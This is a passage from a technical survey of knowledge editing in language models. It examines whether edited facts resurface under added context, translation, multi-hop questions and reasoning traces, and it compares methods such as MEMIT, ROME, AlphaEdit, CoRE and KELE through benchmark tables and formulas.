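| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.1 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 85.2 | 76.3 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 93.6 | 88.0 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 |

MEMIT's success rate fell by almost half when the added sentence contained the original answer. In some of these failures, the model may not have gone back to the original answer. After one edit, the model wrote that the mother tongue of the actor Jalil Lespert was Dutch, the new answer, and that he understood French well. This counted as a failure because the output mentioned French, the original answer. When Park and colleagues looked at only ten tokens of output instead of 50, MEMIT succeeded in 86.5% of cases after a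 sentence related to the original answer, compared with 72.7% in the table. Some of the failures in the longer outputs may therefore be cases where the model gave the new answer and mentioned the original one later.

Fine-tuning looks the most stable, losing only 6.7 points when the added sentence contained the original answer, but this may mean only that the fine-tuned model no longer makes much use of context. The model had largely broken down, answering 6.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 63.9% for the unedited model.

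Park and colleagues tested whether any added text would have the same effect by replacing the related term with a random one, and then the whole sentence with an unrelated one. When the sentence was in the user's turn of a chat, MEMIT succeeded in 73.9% of cases after a sentence related to the original answer, 85.2% with a random term and 87.4% after an unrelated sentence. Without the chat format, the rates were 86.5%, 88.2% and 92.4%. The related term lowered success more when it came from the user, as it would in ordinary use. Park and colleagues suggest that training models to follow users' preferences makes them attend too heavily to what users write.

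CoRE (Context Robust Editing) is their remedy, and it modifies MEMIT in two ways. MEMIT computes each change while placing short generic texts before the prompt, beginning with words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE uses 15 texts built on the subject, the original answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty for hidden states that differ from one text to another:

penalty = λ/(LD) × Σ ‖hᵢ(l) − hⱼ(l)‖²

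The sum runs over the chosen layers l and over every pair i, j of added texts. Here hᵢ(l) is the hidden state at layer l with text i in front of the prompt, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is low, the edit has nearly the same effect whatever comes before the prompt.

When related sentences were added before the prompt, CoRE recovered about half of MEMIT's loss, and it left the model's general abilities about as good as MEMIT did. When the added sentence contained the original answer, CoRE still failed in 44.6% of cases. The method does not act on the original answer. In the toy calculation for the presidential edit, CoRE would correspond to keeping the match c high for more prompts while the other layers still add 2 to Biden. Park and colleagues attribute CoRE's gains to the model paying less attention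 to words related to the original answer. Before editing, such a word got the most attention in the added sentence in 61.8% of cases. This share fell to 57.8% with CoRE and 59.1% with MEMIT, so the shift can explain little of the difference between them.

### Superficial editing

Xie and colleagues, whose presidential example opened the discussion of resurfacing, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the original when a particular text comes first. If f′ is the edited model, x a prompt for the fact, a an added text and ⊕ the joining of two texts, the definition is

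f′(x) = o\* and f′(a ⊕ x) = o.

They used three kinds of added text: a summary of up to three sentences from the Wikipedia article on the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a question containing the subject, relation and original answer, as in the presidential example. They named their two measures OM, for how often the model outputs the original answer, and OP, for how often it rates the original above the new one. The table gives OM / OP in per cent for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact, with generalization measured on the facts used for the summaries:

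| Method | Generalization | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.51 | 49.45 / 51.65 | 30.68 / 35.98 | 29.07 / 31.40 |
| MEND | 65.25 | 35.16 / 39.56 | 34.47 / 38.36 | 33.73 / 38.37 |
| ROME | 94.92 | 54.95 / 58.24 | 61.74 / 64.02 | 38.37 / 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 94.07 | 52.75 / 54.95 | 40.15 / 42.42 | 37.21 / 37.21 |
| PMET | 85.59 | 70.33 / 72.43 | 66.67 / 71.97 | 39.29 / 41.67 |
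| r-ROME | 92.37 | 54.95 / 57.14 | 64.39 / 68.18 | 40.48 / 40.48 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.90 | 72.53 / 73.62 | 68.18 / 71.97 | 34.52 / 35.71 |

r-ROME is a corrected version of ROME. On the same set of facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the original on 94.92% of paraphrases, but the original came back on 54.95% of prompts that began with the summary. Generalizing well to paraphrases therefore gives little protection against added text.

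OM and OP are close in this table, but they can differ widely. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with ZsRE facts and the summary in front, AlphaEdit had an OP of 90.91% and an OM of 27.27%. The model ranked the original answer above the new one almost every time, but it usually wrote something else. OM counts only outputs that match the original answer, so some of these other outputs may have been the original reworded, and the rest were third answers.

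Xie and colleagues kept only the cases in which an added text brought the original answer back after a ROME edit, then did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the cases. These rates therefore don't show how common reversion is among all edits, which is unknown because Xie and colleagues don't report how many facts they screened.

If every prompt in the set reverted under at least one of the three methods used to select it, those methods' OM rates must add up to at least 100%, even if reversion is very rare outside the set. For the question prefix they add up to 109.3%, not far above that minimum. AlphaEdit, PMET, r-ROME and fine-tuning were not used in the selection, so their rates show that facts that revert under one method often revert under others. The samples are also small. The percentages for the summary prefix are consistent with a set of 91 prompts about 59 facts, in which case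 AlphaEdit's 72.53% would be 66 prompts.

Reversion rates are much lower on CHED, which was not filtered for reversion. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports that AlphaEdit succeeded on 88.6% of CHED prompts containing the original answer, so the original answer could have returned on at most 11.4%. In the same table, MEMIT succeeded on 73.6%, far above the 46.4% that Park and colleagues report, so the two studies must differ in model, scoring or another part of the set-up. Neither study supports the idea that most AlphaEdit edits revert once the original answer appears in the text.

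### Copying or recalling

All three texts that Xie and colleagues added contain the original answer, as do the options in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so a model that gives this answer may be copying it from the prompt.

The unedited row in the CHED table indicates how strong copying can be. Unedited Llama-3 gave the false new answer 1.3% of the time without an added sentence and 40.1% of the time with a sentence containing that answer. Pretraining had not taught the model that Michael Jordan plays soccer, so nearly all of that increase must come from the sentence. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 1.0% to 32.6%. Many of the unedited models would have known the true answer, which should make copying harder.

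The 38.8-point increase in Llama-3 is close to the 44.5 points that MEMIT lost when the sentence contained the original answer, so copying could explain most of that loss. The comparison is rough because an edited model may treat context differently and the success rule rejects outputs that contain both answers.

When an added sentence is only related to the original answer, a model can't copy the answer from it but can still guess the answer from the text. After a sentence about FIBA, "basketball" is a likely completion for almost any athlete. In unedited Llama-3, a sentence related to the false new answer raised that answer's rate from 1.3% to 13.0%, a gain of 11.7 points. MEMIT lost 18.2 points after sentences related to the original answer. The difference leaves some room for a remnant of the original answer in the weights, but it is too small and indirect to establish one.

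Research on models' internal states also suggests that models easily copy from the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that a small shift in these states, applied at any of three positions in the prompt, made models copy a false answer from the context. The opposite shift restored the answer from pretraining at only one of the three positions.

A prefix containing a third answer would help separate the two explanations. In the Jordan case, the researcher would put "basketball" several times before the edited prompt, then do the same with "tennis". The third answer should be of the same type as the others, and before the edit the model should give it about as low a probability as the new answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers "basketball" after 55% of the basketball prefixes. If it also answers "tennis" after 50% of the tennis prefixes, copying explains nearly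 all of the original answer's return. If it answers "tennis" after only 10%, something in the model favours "basketball" beyond its presence in the prefix. Xie and colleagues did not run this control. They traced the returning answer to particular attention heads in later layers, but such a head could take "Biden" from either the weights or the prefix.

The control has to use the edited model itself, because editing may change how a model treats any text it is given. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) finds that, even for unedited facts, AlphaEdit's usual locality scores do not guarantee that a model will weigh its own knowledge against a document as it did before. A copying rate from the unedited model, such as the 40.1% for Llama-3, is therefore only an approximate baseline.

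If the model answers "basketball" more often than "tennis", the difference could still come from the general link between Jordan's name and sport in America. Measuring how much that link contributes would require a model that had never learned his profession. Equal rates would not show that the original answer had been replaced either, because the model might copy whatever the prefix contained and still encode the original answer, as every model edited with IKE does.

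## Asking the same question in another language

A question translated into another language normally contains neither the original answer nor the new one, unlike the prefixes that Xie and colleagues used. A model that replies with the original answer therefore can't have copied it from the prompt.

A researcher can use an English sentence to change a model's answer for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then ask for her mother tongue in Chinese and compare the reply with the Chinese words for "English" (the new answer) and "French" (the original). The researcher should also ask the Chinese question before the edit, because a model may give the original answer in English but not in Chinese, and then there is no original Chinese answer to resurface. A model that never learned the fact might still answer "French" because of her name, so the test also needs a never-known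 control.

When the question is translated, the model may also give the new answer in the wrong form, such as "English" in Latin letters in the middle of a Chinese sentence, or a Chinese spelling of a foreign name that differs from the dataset's. Strict scoring counts this as a failure even though the edit has carried over to the other language.

### What a transfer score hides

Most studies report only how often the reply in the second language matches the translated new answer. Suppose researchers make 100 English edits in each of three models and then ask about the same facts in Chinese. With invented numbers, the replies might be:

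| Reply in Chinese | Model that mostly reverts | Model that mostly gives third answers | Model that mostly breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Original answer | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Third answer | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| New answer in English letters | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Unusable text | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each model has a transfer score of 30%, but only the model that mostly reverts gives much evidence that the original answer survived.

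An editing method can get a high cross-language transfer score even when it fails in both languages. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 counterfactual edits about subjects familiar to Chinese readers, such as history and literature, and translated them into English. Their transfer score matches the lower of the two languages' accuracies divided by the higher. After 1,000 Chinese edits to Qwen2-7B, AlphaEdit got only 16.91% of the answer tokens right in Chinese and 17.02% in English, but its transfer score was 99.35%. MEMIT was more accurate in both languages, with 67.56% in Chinese and 22.36% in English, but its transfer score was only 33.10%.

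### Transfer rates from 2023 to 2026

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, ran the first study of this kind on large generative models. They translated part of ZsRE into Chinese and applied seven editing methods to four open models with about seven billion weights each. The table shows how often models edited with MEMIT matched the new answer exactly on rephrased questions, in per cent:

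| Model | English edit, English question | English edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 81.97 | 6.75 | 39.34 | 8.97 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 61.43 | 3.95 | 13.31 | 2.12 |
| Baichuan-7B | 49.66 | 2.51 | 14.75 | 5.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 73.19 | 11.09 | 88.52 | 1.35 |

Some models' weak Chinese explains part of the low transfer from English. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-7B, even edits made in Chinese produced an exact match in Chinese less than 15% of the time, so English edits were unlikely to do better. But Baichuan2, which had the best Chinese of the four models, matched 88.52% of the Chinese edits, and still only 11.09% of the English edits carried over.

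Wang and colleagues also report F1, which measures the word overlap between the reply and the expected answer. MEMIT's English edits to Baichuan-7B scored an F1 of 26.19% on Chinese questions, but KN, which barely edits anything, scored 19.69% on the same questions with no exact matches. Most of MEMIT's score could therefore be reached without a working edit. Since Wang and colleagues compared replies only with the new answer, the replies they counted as failures could be original answers, other answers or unusable text.

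*Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced *CroLin-MQuAKE*, a benchmark that provides each edit in eight languages, including German and Swahili. Its multi-hop questions require the edited fact and at least one other. On LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT averaged between 0.0% and 4.2% accuracy across the languages. Editing methods also struggle with multi-hop questions within one language, so these scores don't isolate the effect of translation. Khandelwal and colleagues sorted errors by type only for methods that keep edits in an external store and look them up. With one of these methods, 60% of a small sample of Hindi edits failed because the system first retrieved the wrong edit and then misjudged whether it contradicted the model's own answer. We can learn little from these failures about what remains in a model after its weights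 are edited, because the method stores edits outside the model.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, edited LLaMA2-Chat-7B in English and tested it in eleven other languages. MEMIT's F1 was 95.44% in English, 64.82% in German, 61.90% in French, 44.54% in Russian and 36.40% in Thai. ROME and two forms of fine-tuning also scored between 35% and 37% in Thai, although their English scores ranged from 52.92% to 99.96%. Their Thai scores would be unlikely to be so similar if any of the edits had transferred, so an unedited model would probably also score about 36%. Chinese has a similar baseline, with the weaker form of fine-tuning scoring 51.81% and MEMIT 52.05%, so a Chinese F1 of about 50% in this study is weak evidence of any transfer.

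Wu and colleagues' own method, X-KDE, averaged 90.24% across the languages. It uses paired English and Chinese examples to train the model to answer from an edit written in its prompt. The edit never enters the weights, so the high score doesn't mean that the original answer is gone. But it does show that a model can take a new fact from English text and state it in another language, so weak language ability can't be the whole reason for MEMIT's failures. After the first stage of training, the remaining errors included replies in English, transliterated names and years in the English format. A second stage, designed to correct these errors, raised the average score by 2.25 points, so for X-KDE, at least, the form of the answer accounted for only a small part of the failures.

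In *CLM-Bench*, the Llama3-8B results also provide a rough baseline. PMET scored about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in, so it had probably changed the model very little. MEMIT scored close to this baseline when the questions and edits were in different languages, with 19.55% on English questions after Chinese edits and 44.42% on Chinese questions after English edits. AlphaEdit scored far lower. After 1,000 Chinese edits, it got 1.85% of answer tokens right in Chinese and 4.12% in English, and its scores on unrelated questions were just as low. The model had broken down, so these failures don't show the original answers resurfacing.

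### Comparing the new answer with the original

In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) used ROME to insert a few facts in English into BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model, then compared the original and new answers in other languages. The model still ranked the original answer above the new one in Hungarian and Greek, but not in Spanish or Vietnamese. Before editing, its rankings of possible answers in Spanish and Vietnamese had been closer to its English rankings than those in Hungarian and Greek. The sample was very small, but it suggests that when an edit fails to carry over to another language, the model may still favour the original answer.

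Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English on CounterFact facts and measured how often the new answer became more probable than the original in each language, in per cent:

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
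| ROME | 50.78 | 72.62 | 49.61 | 46.70 | 33.59 |
| MEMIT | 5.15 | 13.02 | 7.09 | 8.65 | 0.87 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.99 | 89.61 | 58.74 | 54.08 | 57.86 |

MEMIT failed even in English here, so its row roughly shows how an unedited model would score. Compared with that baseline, AlphaEdit's English edits had a large effect in every language. In Chinese, the original answer was still at least as probable as the new one in about 42% of cases after AlphaEdit edits and about 66% after ROME edits.

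Like earlier comparisons of two answers, these figures don't show what the model would have written. They also have a chance level of about 50%, because if an edit erased the original answer in Hindi without supplying the new one, the model would favour each about half the time. AlphaEdit's scores of 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese are close enough to chance that some of the apparent transfer may be loss of the original answer. The German score of 89.61% is much clearer evidence of transfer.

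### Separate copies or an edit tied to its wording

Failed transfer has two main explanations. A model may store facts partly separately by language, so an English edit leaves the Chinese copy unchanged. Alternatively, the languages may share one store, but the edit may take effect only for prompts whose internal representation resembles that of the English prompt.

If a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language, an English edit should leave the original answer about as probable in Chinese as it was before, and the model should often know a fact in one language but not in another. If the edit is tied to its wording, it should transfer better the more closely the translated prompt matches the edited one. Edits should also fail within English when new wording changes the model's representation of the subject, as they often did when Ma and colleagues replaced the subject's name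 with a pronoun.

Both explanations predict that the original answer will return in Chinese, so its return alone doesn't show which is correct. If each language has its own copy of the fact, the edit could have replaced the English answer and left the Chinese one intact. If the languages share one copy, the original answer is still stored for both, and the edit only suppresses it when the prompt is close enough to the edited one.

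In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) looked for separate copies of facts across 13 languages in models with about seven billion weights. The models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language. Pretraining therefore often left a fact available in one language and not in another, as separate storage predicts. Ifergan and colleagues then edited 500 known facts in each language and counted how often the translated new answer appeared in the others. For pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM-7B knew in one language an average of 36% of the facts it knew in the other, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over.

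They conclude that a model can answer consistently in two languages without a shared representation. However, their measure depends on an edit to a shared store spreading to every language, and an edit tied to its wording would produce the same low number. The 36% also limits how many failures could be cases of resurfacing. For about two thirds of the facts, BLOOM did not reliably give the correct answer in the second language before the edit, so there was no correct original to resurface.

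Edits carried over best between languages with the same script, which has two possible explanations. French and Italian texts may share names and sources, so pretraining may build a common representation. But a name such as "Danielle Darrieux" is also spelled the same in both languages, so it gives the edited layer a similar key, while in Chinese the name is a different string of tokens. Qi and colleagues' result for Hungarian, which uses the Latin alphabet, suggests that a shared script is not enough for an edit to carry over.

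Verma and colleagues measured the match itself. For ROME, the share of the English edit that reaches a translated prompt at the edited layer is

α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where k₁ is the key for the subject in English, k₂ is the key in the other language, and C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer receives from ordinary text. The edited prompt itself has α = 1. At layer 20, α averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. It plays the same part as the match c in the toy calculation for the presidential edit.

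A weak match is only part of the problem. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit writes into the layer's output, and r₂ the change that an edit made directly in the second language would write. The English edit delivers αr₁ when the model needs r₂. Verma and colleagues split the error into two parts:

‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

Here γr₁ is the part of r₂ along r₁, and r₂⊥ is the part perpendicular to it. For German, the average values give a squared error of roughly (0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913², or 0.07 + 0.83. More than nine tenths of this error therefore comes from r₂⊥, which the English edit cannot supply, however strongly it affects the German prompt.

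They tested this by fine-tuning layers 16 to 25 to give translations of the same fact similar representations. In Chinese, α rose from 0.086 to 0.579, but ROME's success rate rose only from 33.59% to 39.51%. In German, α rose from 0.212 to 0.858 and the success rate fell from 72.62% to 61.17%. A poor match at the edited layer therefore can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points, which may have offset some of the gain.

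The right-angled part doesn't show that there are separate copies either. The German edit has to produce "Englisch" and the Chinese edit a different word, so the two changes could differ even if they acted on a shared store. The same is true of Hu and colleagues' finding that MEMIT's weight changes for Chinese and English edits were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042. MEMIT computes each change from the keys of the edited prompts, so different keys lead to different changes wherever the facts are stored. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

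A cleaner test would start with a fact that the model can only have learned in one language. Researchers could train a model on English documents about an invented person and then ask about that person in Chinese. If the model answers correctly, it must be using what it learned in English. If an English edit then changes the answer in English but the model still gives the original answer in Chinese, a separate Chinese copy of the fact from pretraining can't be the reason.

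## Multi-hop questions and reasoning traces

A translated question still asks for the edited fact. A multi-hop question asks for something that follows from it. In the presidential case, "Who is the wife of the president of the United States?" combines two facts:

- before the edit: (United States, president, Joe Biden) and (Joe Biden, spouse, Jill Biden)
- after the edit: (United States, president, Donald Trump) and (Donald Trump, spouse, Melania Trump)

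The edit changes only who is president. The model already learned in pretraining whom Trump married, so if it uses the new answer as ordinary knowledge, it should now say Melania Trump. If it says Jill Biden, it has returned to the original answer to the two-hop question.

The return of the original answer doesn't prove that the model still encodes Biden as president. Pretraining text often puts Jill Biden's name next to "first lady", so the model may have learned the two-hop answer as a separate fact that it can recall without looking up the president. An edit to the presidency leaves this shortcut in place, and Ju and colleagues (2024) found that models often rely on such shortcuts.

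Two benchmarks from 2023 made testing for these consequences standard. Zhong, Wu and colleagues built MQuAKE, whose most used version has 3,000 cases, divided equally between chains of two, three and four facts. In one case, two edits make the music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and Taloga the capital of India. The answer to "What is the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged?" should change from Washington to Taloga. Because each case records both answers, researchers can count how often a model returns to the original answer separately from its other errors. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built RippleEdits, which also tests whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same. For example, changing a country's president should not change its capital.

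### The leftover-knowledge hypothesis

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, proposed that edited models fail multi-hop questions because part of the original single-hop fact is left over. In their example, an edit changes the president from Obama to Biden, but a model edited with ROME still names Michelle Obama as the president's wife. They measured the leftover with a Retain Score:

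RS = (D(o) − μ) / σ

Here D(o) is the logit of the original answer on the edited prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits over the whole vocabulary. A score of 10 means the original answer's logit is ten standard deviations above the mean. Unedited GPT-J answered correctly more often on facts with higher scores.

They then edited GPT-J with ROME on the MQuAKE cases, added up the scores of all the edited facts in each case, and grouped the cases by total. As the total rose, the model gave the original multi-hop answer more often and the correct new answer less often.

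This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible causes. The total tends to rise with the number of edits in a case, and cases with more edits are harder regardless of how much of the original facts remains. Facts that the model knew best before the edit are also the most likely to have shortcuts. And a high score doesn't require any memory of the fact, because after "The President of the United States is" any politician's name gets a higher logit than an unrelated word like "teaspoon". Unedited GPT-J scored mostly between 10 and 15, and after ROME many scores were still between 5 and 10. Without a control, such as the score of a politician who never held the office, it is unclear how much of the remaining score comes from the original fact.

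Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the leftover. ROME looks for a value that makes the new answer probable. Their method, KELE, looks for a value that also keeps this penalty low:

penalty = max(0, D(o) − D(k))

where D(k) is the k-th highest logit. The penalty pushes the original answer down the ranking, and a larger k pushes it further. KELE doesn't erase the original answer first and insert the new one afterwards. It optimises both aims together and then makes a single change to one matrix, as ROME does.

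The table gives their results for GPT-J on MQuAKE, in per cent. The averages cover three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question after worked examples, and the question after examples with step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Correct answer, average | Original answer, average | Correct answer, step by step | Original answer, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.47 | 35.22 | 8.92 | 55.48 |
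| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 6.94 | 33.27 | 11.47 | 53.40 |
| MEMIT | 9.09 | 27.35 | 18.07 | 42.95 |
| ROME | 14.56 | 18.40 | 27.46 | 28.71 |
| KELE | 24.04 | 13.00 | 43.18 | 19.46 |

Original answers returned far more often on multi-hop questions than on paraphrases. With step-by-step prompts, the model edited with MEMIT gave the original answer about three quarters as often as the unedited model did, and the model edited with ROME about half as often. KELE lowered this rate further and raised the share of correct answers from 27.46% to 43.18%, but more than a third of its outputs were neither the original nor the correct answer. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 10.32% with ROME to 12.04% with KELE.

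Part of KELE's gain over ROME may come from editing a different layer rather than from the penalty. Zhang and colleagues ran ROME with its published settings, which edit GPT-J at layer 5, but applied KELE at layer 12 on MQuAKE. Their trials with different values of k are better evidence of the penalty's effect. As k rose, original answers became steadily rarer. Correct answers peaked at k = 1 and then levelled off or declined, perhaps because stronger erasure disturbed the model in other ways.

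Even so, "erasure" is too strong a word. The penalty falls to zero once the original answer has dropped far enough down the ranking on the edited prompt, so it stops pushing that answer lower. In the toy calculation for the presidential edit, KELE would make the edited layer subtract from Biden's logit as well as add to Trump's, but the other layers would still add 2 to Biden's, so the original fact would be suppressed more effectively rather than replaced.

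One of their examples also shows how hard it is to tell where an original answer comes from. Two edits change the birthplace of football from England to Hong Kong, and the continent of Hong Kong from Asia to Africa. The test question is "Which continent does the nation where the Italian Football Federation originates from belong to?" The model edited with ROME answered Europe, which counts as a return to the original answer. But Italy is in Europe, so the model could have reached that answer without using either edited fact.

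### Rebuilding an answer from related facts

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, studied this route deliberately. They changed Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world, and then looked for chains of simple questions that lead back to Hogwarts. One chain goes through a friend and his house:

1. Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? Ron Weasley.
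2. Which house is Ron Weasley in? Gryffindor.
3. Which school does Gryffindor belong to? Hogwarts.

Their measure, Indirect Fact Recovery (IFR), compares how reliably the model gets through such chains before and after an edit. For chain i with n(i) questions, let R(i) be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the expected answer at each step, and R′(i) the same product for the edited model. Then

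IFR = [Σ (R′(i) / R(i)) / √n(i)] / [Σ 1 / √n(i)]

Dividing by √n(i) gives shorter chains more weight. In the worked example, the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 before the edit and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 after it. Their products are about 0.69 and 0.48, so the chain keeps roughly 70% of its original strength.

To find the chains, Baser and colleagues had the unedited model reason step by step about a fact, extracted triples from its output, and had people remove the false ones. Their dataset, KnowGIC, contains 1,406 chains of one to five questions, including 100 for the Harry Potter case. After an AlphaEdit edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy was perfect, but 80 of those 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. IFR was 0.200 for the direct question, 0.814 for two-step chains, 0.736 for three-step chains and 0.402 for five-step chains. Baser and colleagues report 0.780 for the whole case,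 but averaging the scores for each length with their weights gives about 0.63.

A high IFR shows only that enough related facts remain for somebody to work out the original answer. Most questions in a chain are not about the edited fact. After Harry changes schools, Gryffindor should still belong to Hogwarts and Ron should still be in Gryffindor. Only the question about Harry's schoolmates clearly depends on the edit. The tester also chooses the order of the questions, and the model never has to conclude that Harry went to Hogwarts.

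The original answer can resurface even if the edit perfectly replaced the one fact it targeted. A model that never learned the name of Harry's school, but learned everything else about his friends, teachers and house, could also infer that he attends Hogwarts. Recovering the original answer is therefore not evidence that the original fact survived the edit. It does show that the new answer contradicts other facts the model has learned, and so is not yet ordinary knowledge.

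A researcher could separate the two explanations by also editing the connecting facts, so that Ron, Gryffindor and the teachers all belong to Ilvermorny, and then repeating the questions. If the model still answered Hogwarts, a remnant of the original fact would be a more likely source, although the model might still be reaching that answer through an unedited connection. Synthetic documents can change many such connections at once, and Slocum and colleagues tested whether claims implanted this way hold up under longer reasoning.

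Across KnowGIC, low recovery often came with damage to related knowledge. Baser and colleagues measured this damage with a score called Preservation, which compares how often the model gives the right answer to connected facts about other subjects before and after the edit. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | IFR | Preservation | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 | 0.792 |
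| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 | 0.958 |
| RECT | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.708 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 | 0.696 | 0.875 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 | 0.833 |

RECT and PRUNE are designed to limit the side effects of editing. ROME had the lowest IFR, but it also lost the most related knowledge. If an edited model no longer knows which school Gryffindor belongs to, the reasoning chain breaks, and IFR falls even though the model handles Harry's school no better. Results for IKE confirm that a low IFR doesn't prove that an edit removed anything. IKE changes no weights, so both models tested kept everything they had learned in pretraining, yet IFR was 0.756 on Llama and only 0.247 on Qwen2.5-7B.

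### When the edited fact is a middle step

Each question in these chains names its own subject, but in a single multi-hop question the model must find the middle subject itself, and edits made for direct questions may then have no effect.

Suppose an edit changes basketball's country of origin from the United States to Italy. ROME computes its change from the hidden state at the word "basketball" in the prompt "Basketball originated in". The question "In which country did Michael Jordan's sport originate?" doesn't mention basketball, so the model has to retrieve the sport from Jordan's name before it can look up the country. By then, processing may have passed the edited layer, and the later layers, which the edit did not change, can still supply the original answer, the United States.

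Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, traced this process to individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They distinguish value neurons, which directly raise the probability of the final answer, from query neurons, which contribute little to the answer themselves but activate value neurons in later layers. They argue that the unnamed middle subject, basketball in this example, acts through query neurons. An edit that misses these neurons, or the later value neurons they activate, leaves the original route partly intact.

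In GPT-J, query neurons became active one or two layers before the corresponding value neurons. When Yang and colleagues switched off the 100 most important query neurons in a single layer, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. This supports a causal link between the two groups. Their exact locations are less certain, because Yang and colleagues place GPT-J's main value neurons in layers 28 to 30, and the model has only 28 layers.

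Their method, also called ACE, finds the most important query and value layers and edits both. They tested it on MQuAKE questions that the unedited models had answered correctly, so there was an original answer to lose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct and multi-hop questions:

| Method | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, multi-hop | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
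| ROME | 64.2 | 35.04 | 51.8 | 28.79 |
| MEMIT | 62.8 | 38.58 | 53.6 | 18.67 |
| PMET | 81.6 | 37.01 | 75.6 | 20.78 |
| ACE | 99.8 | 46.45 | 99.4 | 58.24 |

Much of ACE's advantage over ROME may come from its direct edits succeeding more often. On Qwen3-8B, ROME's multi-hop accuracy is about 56% of its direct accuracy, and ACE's is about 59%. On GPT-J, ACE does worse than ROME by this rough measure. The fairest comparison is with PMET, because ACE uses PMET to make its edits. PMET's ratio on Qwen3-8B is only about 27%, so choosing the layers differently seems to help there. When Yang and colleagues left the three most important query layers of Qwen3-8B unedited, multi-hop accuracy fell from 58.24% to 45.26%, while direct accuracy fell only to 91.3%. This is the best evidence that query layers matter for the middle step.

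Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of edits in a chain. On GPT-J, ROME answered 44.51% of questions correctly with one edited fact in the chain, but only 5.06% with four. This is another reason to doubt the Retain Score experiment, where cases with more edits tend to have higher totals. For chains with one edit, MEMIT scored higher than ACE on GPT-J, at 64.30% to 45.26%. Yang and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their results don't show how often a model that failed had returned to the original answer.

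### Models that write out their reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can show where the original answer comes back. It can also help bring that answer back, because everything the model writes becomes context for what follows. If a trace about the presidential edit mentions Biden's cabinet, the model has in effect written its own context prefix. Unlike with the prefixes that Xie and colleagues added, the model can't have copied the trace's first mention of Biden from the prompt, unless the question already names him.

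Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used ZsRE facts, let the model generate freely and had another language model judge the answers. Their score for dependent questions, called portability, covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and further reasoning. After single edits, the percentages of correct answers were:

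| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 36.00 | 42.00 | 17.99 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.00 | 24.00 | 8.88 |
| SCR | 85.00 | 84.00 | 41.87 |

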